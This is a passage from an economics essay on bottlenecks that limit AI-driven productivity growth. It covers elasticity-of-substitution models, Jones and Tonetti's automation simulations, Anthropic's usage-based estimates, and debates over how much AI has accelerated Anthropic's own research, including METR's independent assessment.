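| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

At σ = 0 the second formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's ceiling with a share of income in place of a share of time. Amdahl's law is therefore the most pessimistic case only if resources can move between tasks. If they can't, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, doing a third of the tasks infinitely well does not raise output.

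The 78 percent figure rests on the optimistic assumption that whatever AI frees is equally useful for every remaining task. Accountants may be able to learn nursing, but they can't do the work of a power station. If the freed workers can only do the other human tasks, and the tasks that machines already do get no extra resources, the gain at σ = 0.3 is about 48 percent. Over decades, investment would also supply more machines and bring the gain closer to 78 percent.

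Reallocation also matters for a claim in the slides Jones showed at Stanford in May 2026, that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With equally important links and σ = 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if resources stay where they are and 15-fold if those from the 17 links move to the last three. Conversable Economist cites a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, here half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That matches the first formula, without reallocation, at σ = 0.2. The second formula, with reallocation, gives 138 percent.

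The right formula depends on how long people have to adjust. In the first months after a breakthrough, few people will have changed occupation, so the first formula is a reasonable guide, but it is a poor one for a 20-year forecast. Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their long-run simulations, where the exponent 1/(1 − σ) appears, so their 18 percent is not their forecast of AI's effect.

### Evidence from past automation

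If tasks are complements, something that becomes much cheaper should take a shrinking share of income. Computers fit this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of income in US private business going to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers took on many more tasks over the same years, which by itself should have raised their share, so the fall is better evidence for complements than it first appears. But it supports any value of σ below 1 and doesn't single out 0.3.

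They also ask how much past productivity growth came from automation. By productivity they mean total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. Firms in their model switch a task to a machine at the moment when both methods cost the same, so the switch saves nothing that day. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly while people improve slowly. This gives:

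productivity growth = baseline + (share of income going to machines) × (machines' advantage)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus every other source of growth. The advantage is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 percent a year and an advantage of at least 3.6 points. Machines earned an average of 35 percent of income. Multiplying the advantage by that share and adding the baseline gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the growth in official statistics.

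They then suppose that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving only at the tasks they already did. As those tasks become cheap, machines' share of income falls from 35 percent in 1950 to almost zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent that year. Further improvements then make hardly any difference, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth disappears. In this account, better machines produced lasting growth only because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

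Individual industries show smaller losses than the whole economy. If automation had stopped in 1987, carmaking would have lost 57 percent of its productivity growth, retail and software about 50 percent each, and computer manufacturing 20 percent. The later starting date explains part of the difference, since the loss builds up over time.

The 87 percent comes from a thought experiment that assumes machines would have improved just as fast if firms couldn't put them to new uses. Inventors would probably have worked on different problems in that case. The figure has also varied. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation in this sense. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's contribution to economic growth at around half.

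### Simulations of future growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the economy can then afford more research. They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of past automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

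In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but the earlier years still show how fast growth would rise. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent in the early 2020s, about twice the actual US rate, so its economy was already on a different path from the real one.

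What happens in the very long run depends on whether people must always do some task:

- **Some tasks always need a person.** Growth rises for a while and then sinks to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which the simulations set at 0.5 percent a year. This is Baumol's cost disease for the whole economy.
- **Machines eventually do every task.** Nothing slow remains, and growth explodes.
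- **The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.** Growth can settle at a constant rate or explode, depending on how strongly ideas, machines and output reinforce one another.

If AI follows past patterns, the three cases look the same for about 75 years, so a forecast for the next few decades doesn't depend on whether robots will ever do jobs such as running a kindergarten. If all machines improve like computers, the cases differ noticeably within about 40 years.

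Jones and Tonetti released another version of their paper in May 2026, and Jones presented new simulation results that month. In the scenario based on past patterns, the results changed little. Income in 2060 is now 15 percent above the path of constant growth, compared with 13 percent in March and 19 percent in January. The fast scenario, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", changed more, and its projected growth in 2040 is now 13 percent instead of just under 10.

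Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports the same 13 percent, with a σ of 0.2. A lower σ alone should slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too. Bayesian Investor expects robots to take over physical work much sooner than the model allows.

### How much the results depend on the inputs

The value of σ is based mainly on studies of a different elasticity, the one between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, and Young, who found 0.4 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7.

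Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates for capital and labor are upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can shift towards products and methods that need less of the tasks people do, or it can give some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, while σ measures only the first, so σ must be lower. This is a good reason to think that σ is well below 1. But an upper limit of 0.3 is equally compatible with a σ of 0.1, and if the limit is really 0.5 or 0.7, σ could be above 0.3.

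The speed of automation is even less certain. No statistical office counts how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks for each part of the economy and estimate, decade by decade, how much of each task machines did. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

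A task counts only if it existed throughout the period and people could in principle do it. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti warned that this use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. They had considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry instead, but decided that would be too much work.

They also assume that, on average, the tasks firms automate cost at least as much in labor as those that people keep. The assumption seems plausible, since expensive tasks are the most tempting to automate, but they didn't measure it.

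Changing the inputs changes the historical results a lot:

| US private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline growth per year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' advantage per year, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

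If ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate twofold, the measured advantage of machines almost disappears, and other sources could explain nearly all productivity growth. Machines might still have a large advantage, because the 0.1 is only a minimum, but the data would no longer show it.

The column for σ = 0.5 has a different problem. A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen without further automation, because everything apart from machines was getting worse by at least 0.9 percent a year. That is hard to believe of an economy that produced container shipping and better management. It suggests σ is lower than 0.5 or the automation rate is too high.

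The same inputs determine whether growth eventually explodes in the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between ideas and output with a number they call Φ (phi), and give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. If the feedback strength is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before and growth settles at a constant rate, whereas above 1 growth accelerates without limit.

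With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, g at 3 percent and σ at 0.3, Φ is 0.98. If σ is 0.5 instead, Φ is 1.3, and growth explodes even though machines improve no faster than in the past. If the automation rate is half as high, Φ is 0.57, and growth stays low. The inputs aren't known well enough to choose between these outcomes. The slow start appears in every version of the past-patterns simulation, so it is more reliable than any of the model's predictions about the distant future.

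### Estimates from how people use Claude

Growth models start from decades of historical data. Anthropic instead started from a million conversations with its AI system Claude for the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It estimated how much faster Claude made each kind of task, then added up the time savings across US occupations. If everyone adopted AI for these tasks, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years.

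Anthropic then made two corrections. Claude sometimes fails, so the first multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate on that task. The second allowed for tasks that limit one another within a job. A teacher who prepares lessons faster with AI still spends as long in the classroom. Anthropic represented this with a CES formula for each occupation and tried different values of σ:

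| σ between the tasks of a job | Claude's consumer app | Business use through the programming interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 1 (original estimate) | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 1, adjusted for success | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The two corrections together cut the estimate by more than half. The estimate for business use is more sensitive to σ because businesses use AI for a narrower set of tasks, many of them in programming, so more of each job stays as slow as before. Even so, Anthropic calculates that one extra percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

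Suppose half of someone's working time goes to tasks that AI makes four times faster. At σ = 1, Anthropic's formula gives a speedup of 2 for the whole job. At σ = 0.5, it becomes Amdahl's formula and gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6. The original estimate of 1.8 points was therefore more optimistic than Amdahl's law.

Values of σ below 0.5 give lower results than Amdahl's law because the formula keeps the time for each task fixed, as if the teacher spent the hours saved on lesson plans writing more lesson plans. If workers can instead spend saved time wherever it helps most, Amdahl's result is the lowest possible, so the row for σ = 0.5 is a better lower limit than results for smaller values of σ.

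The estimate is quite sensitive to which tasks are included. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in its sample, because that threshold reproduced an earlier result from a smaller sample. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times raises the original estimate from 1.8 points to roughly 5, a bigger change than moving σ from 0.5 to 1.5 makes.

Claude itself also produced many of the underlying estimates. The conversations are from 2025, when models were much less capable. Success rates depend on the users too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that people with more experience with Claude were more likely to get successful answers.

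Other economists estimate smaller gains. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity over the next decade, and Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because labor productivity, which Anthropic estimated, also rises when firms invest in more equipment. The difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's shows that choices about which tasks AI affects, and by how much, can change a result sevenfold even without any disagreement about σ.

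### From an economy to one organization

Jones also applies the weak-link argument to individual companies. Jones's slides from May point out that Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell the iPhone and support its customers, and that failing at any of these can greatly reduce its value. The same reasoning applies to a company, but the numerical estimates from growth models mostly don't.

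The share s in the formulas is a share of income or cost, not of elapsed time. In the earlier example of a product change, drafting took 15 of the 60 days but 15 of the 24 person-days of labor. If every hour costs the same, instant drafting could cut the labor cost per change by a factor of up to 2.67, but cycle time by a factor of at most 1.33. Like Baumol's model, growth models leave out waiting time, so they apply to an organization's throughput and costs but not to its cycle times.

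The elasticity also depends on the size of the unit studied and how long it has to adjust. For a single product change, σ is close to 0. Over a year, the manufacturer can favor changes that need less testing. Customers can also switch to a competitor whose products need fewer approvals, which counts as substitution for the economy but not for the firm that loses them. An estimate of 0.3 for the whole economy could therefore be too high for one project. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 for software production is closer to the scale of an organization, but it covers only one kind of work.

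The most useful question to take from the growth models is probably whether resources can move. With one test rig, the manufacturer completed three changes in 60 days both before and after AI sped up drafting. This is the first formula at σ = 0, where no resources move and faster drafting adds no output. If the firm spends its savings from drafting on more rigs and technicians, it moves towards the second formula.

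This is easier for a firm than for a country in that a firm can hire testers from elsewhere, while a country has to train them or attract them from abroad. But it is also harder, because a firm can't easily turn a drafter into an executive whom the board trusts to approve a product, even though it can turn one into a technician within months.

Scarcity also raises the price of the slow tasks. A company that gets AI before its competitors can hire more test engineers at the going wage. If every manufacturer does the same, test engineers' pay rises, as Baumol's argument predicts, and they receive part of the gain from AI. A pilot at one firm can't measure this wage increase, so it may overstate what the firm will save once the whole industry has the same tools.

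A firm's gains from automation can follow the same timing as those in Jones and Tonetti's model. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on people who check invoices, and an AI system would do the work equally well for the same amount. Switching saves nothing in the first year, and a manager who judges the project then will call it a failure. If the system's price falls by 30 percent a year while wages rise by 3 percent, the company saves $33,000 in the second year and $57,000 in the third. Once invoice checking costs almost nothing, further price cuts save little more, and new savings have to come from tasks that people still do.

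## What do AI companies' own research operations show about bottlenecks?

AI companies handed much of their own work to AI early, and their staff can use models that nobody outside has, so bottlenecks should appear at these companies sooner than elsewhere. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day, on average, as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021 but began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

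Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true factor was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

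Anthropic describes its bottleneck in human code review as a sign of Amdahl's law. The company faced another bottleneck because staff came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than it could pursue.

Engineers merge code after it passes review, so the eightfold figure counts only code that got through the review bottleneck. Reviewers must have handled about eight times as many lines per engineer, either with help from Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer or by reading each line less carefully. Anthropic gives no review times, so outsiders can't tell whether changes also waited longer for review.

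Some steps of research have sped up much more than others. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude is less reliable at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

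Anthropic argues that research would still accelerate if Claude never became good at choosing directions, because each person could direct much more work. If choosing directions took 5 percent of the effort and everything else became instant, Amdahl's formula would give a 20-fold speedup. But everything else includes experiments that run on computers for days, and that time would not appear in a record of researchers' working hours.

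### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used the eightfold figure in July 2026 to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output. An uplift of 3 would mean that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything, including thinking and talking, three times as fast. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

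The eightfold figure measures the increase in the amount of code written, so it can't be used in Amdahl's formula as the increase in coding speed. The formula assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 8 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78. The researcher then completes 1.78 times as many projects and writes only 1.78 times as much code.

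If coding became instant, a researcher who had spent half their time on it could do twice as much of the other work. If code and other work were strict complements, that work would need twice as much code, so code output could at most double. An eightfold rise is impossible under those assumptions. More generally, the cap is 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of time that coding used to take, so an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least 87.5 percent of the time.

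To see what is possible, Kwa used the CES production function from growth models. Let g be the speedup of coding per hour, M the rise in code output, and U the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time optimally:

U = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When σ is exactly 1, these reduce to U = M^β, which is the square root of 8, or 2.83. For any other σ, one can set M to 8 and solve for g and U:

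| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the row for σ = 0.5, coding is 23.3 times faster, but researchers spend about a third as much time on it, so they write eight times as much code. They spend the time they save on other work, which rises by a factor of 1.66. At σ = 0.5, total output rises by the harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66, which is 2/(1/8 + 1/1.66), or about 2.75. In the row for σ = 2, coding is only 4.8 times faster, but researchers still write eight times as much code because they do little besides coding.

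Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and researchers to spend less than 17 percent of their time on coding. A survey of how Anthropic's staff divide their time would narrow the range further.

This conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found for software production. In Kwa's model, a σ of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times faster, with researchers spending 1.5 percent of their time on it. The estimates differ in scope, since Demirer and colleagues followed code through to released software, while Kwa modeled the work of one researcher. But both treat every line or commit as equally useful. If much of the new code is worth little, the true σ could be higher than 0.25 for released software and lower than 0.5 for research.

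The uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly by luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to e² (about 7.4). If code output had risen 30-fold instead, the uplift would be 3.5 at σ = 0.5, 5.5 at σ = 1 and 8.5 at σ = 2. As output keeps growing, users of this method will need to know σ much more precisely.

### How much of the new code counts

The estimate depends on a line of code in 2026 being worth as much as a line in 2024. Kwa gives several reasons why it might not be.

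AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. That interval is based on only ten developers, who used much older models. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.

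He doubts that wordiness distorts the figure by much more than a factor of 2. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Newer models don't seem to be much wordier than their predecessors, so wordiness probably doesn't explain most of that later rise.

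Researchers may also use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code that redoes a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If AI makes a tool 25 times faster to write and someone then decides it is worth making, the tool should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the same amount of handwritten code. But even a large volume of code at that value would add little research.

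This last argument assumes that people spend their time sensibly. They may instead write code with AI because it is fun or because company policy encourages it. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had little practice with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff, but people who misjudge the benefit that badly could easily spend too much time on code.

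Kwa also considered that AI might speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. He assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of the coding time, an eightfold rise in lines implies that low-stakes code became 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.49. With other plausible splits, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

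His overall estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. He may be underestimating the gain in one respect, because he assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the work. If AI made that half 1.3 times faster, the uplift at σ = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The case against strict complementarity is also weaker than an eightfold rise in code output against a cap of 2 suggests. If AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that is useless, real code output has risen only 2.2-fold. The cap would also be higher if AI sped up other work. The evidence still counts against a σ of 0 for a researcher's work as a whole, though not for any single project.

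### Computing power as the other input

A researcher who can write ten experiments in a day still needs chips to run them. AI can therefore speed up a company's overall progress by less than it speeds up its researchers' work. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa considers this statement compatible with his own estimate.

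To connect the two, he used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

speedup of research = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The exponents give labor slightly more weight than computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, the second factor is 1, and an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.52.

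The poll of Anthropic's staff is hard to take at face value. By the formula, an uplift of 4 would speed up research by a factor of 2.14, but Anthropic had said it was well short of a doubling. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt writes that, on a straightforward reading, the fourfold claim would mean Anthropic would be no worse off if it gave up AI help and its technical staff instead worked four hours, without tiring, for every hour they work now. People who say they get four times as much done probably mean something weaker.

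A formula with fixed exponents sets σ between labor and computing power at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee for each 1 percent fall in the relative price, which gives a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, and a laboratory short of chips can make up for it with cleverer researchers.

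They then changed one assumption and got the opposite result. The second model counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than computing power itself. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

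If a laboratory has ten times as much computing power per researcher as it had a few years ago, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, the number of large experiments per researcher has not changed. Over the decade that Whitfill and Wu studied, models grew so fast that the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests that computing power substitutes for researchers if its price is measured per calculation, because that price fell, but complements them if its price is measured per large experiment, because that price rose.

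The choice between the two models depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Anthropic's essay describes a case where they didn't predict them well. In April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One case can't settle the choice, but in this one, inexpensive research still needed large experiments.

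The data are also too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their data also end before AI agents did much research.

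### Whether faster research can feed itself

The value of σ matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more copies of it, and those copies find better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with this equation:

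rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and θ (theta) is a constant.
- F is research effort, which combines labor and computing power with elasticity σ.
- φ (phi) measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later progress.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

Growth becomes explosive if the rate of improvement rises more than in proportion to A. If σ is above 1 and the number of chips is fixed, research effort eventually grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms mean more AI researchers. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon add almost nothing, because they lack the chips to test their ideas. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the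 research effort. Explosive growth would require φ alone to exceed 1, which would mean progress could explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have since written for METR about a newer paper on whether this kind of feedback could sustain itself. The assumption of a fixed number of chips is also less realistic for a company than for a thought experiment. Kwa notes that computing power was tripling every year in mid-2026, which by Greenblatt's exponents speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even if labor stays the same. A bottleneck slows a company much less if the company can buy more of the scarce resource.

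### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

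Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material.

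Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Measure | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
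| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls from two years' worth of progress to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

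The estimate also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The data no longer fit that pattern once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, that forecast was too low, even though Greenblatt explicitly allows for a shortage of computing power.

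The index mostly covers tasks with clear, checkable answers, which AI developers can improve fastest because a computer can score millions of attempts. The figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's AI is improving twice as fast at work that is hard to score. It also measures how quickly scores rise, which is closest to throughput, and not the cycle time of any one research project.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment highly uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Its reasons for crediting AI are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

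A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concludes that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

According to Lorica, METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't check how METR reached this conclusion. It is still stronger evidence than a company's own assurance, because METR is independent and saw the data. The finding also doesn't rule out current limits. A chip shortage could be slowing Anthropic's research now, and progress could still accelerate if the company gets more chips.

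### How much faster researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's result and infers that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each accounts for half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much AI contributes to it.

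Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so she gives each an exponent of one half. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labor uplift has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

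These numbers are much higher than Kwa's 2.5, but his estimate covers the second quarter of 2026 and includes only gains from coding. Models improved over the following months, and they help with more than coding. A fourfold difference is still large for two estimates about the same company a few months apart.

Cotra presents her result as a reason to expect very fast progress, but it is also an example of a bottleneck. If she is right, AI made researchers about ten times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast because slower inputs limited the gain. An organization that measured only its staff's speedup would have overestimated the speedup in its overall progress about fivefold.

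### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments didn't grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute, which is used to test ideas.

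He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, and Anthropic responds by doubling research compute on top of the growth it had already planned, the speedup is 2^0.55 × 2^0.45, or 1.46 × 1.37, which equals 2. Labor gets 55 percent of the credit and computing power gets 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent includes both effects, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent of the acceleration, and research compute accounts for another 36 percent.

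This would also reduce Cotra's estimate of the uplift. If research compute rises in step with labor, a labor uplift of two to three makes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, and the calculation needs no squaring. The result is close to Kwa's 2.5, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Tadepalli's figure depends on how much research compute grew. A company that takes chips for experiments from training or from serving paying customers gives up more with each additional chip. If AI made researchers four times as productive but Anthropic only doubled research compute relative to its earlier path, AI's share would be 57 percent. The share would fall below half only if research compute rose at least 2.8-fold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly reporting how AI companies allocate their computing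 power. Several years of data that separated research from training would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's argument.

Part of this disagreement is about what it means for AI to cause the acceleration. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra chips without AI. If both count as effects of AI, METR's 80 percent can be right even if research compute grew a lot. Tadepalli asks how much each input contributed, which matters more to someone who wants to slow AI development. A government can limit chips more easily than the help researchers get from AI, and he concludes that his result favors limits on research compute.

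The same distinction matters in other organizations. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example buys nine more test rigs because AI has sped up drafting. The extra product changes depend on both the AI and the rigs, so another manufacturer that copied the AI system but not the rigs would still complete only three changes in 60 days. A manager at the first manufacturer could nonetheless credit AI with all of the extra changes, since nobody would have bought the rigs without it.

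### Hospitals and ministries

Anthropic doesn't expect other organizations to speed up as much as its own research. It argues in its essay that even if AI could build its own successors, people would still have to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects, and elections would still take place on the dates a constitution sets. A software laboratory is also a poor guide to a hospital or a government ministry for more ordinary reasons.

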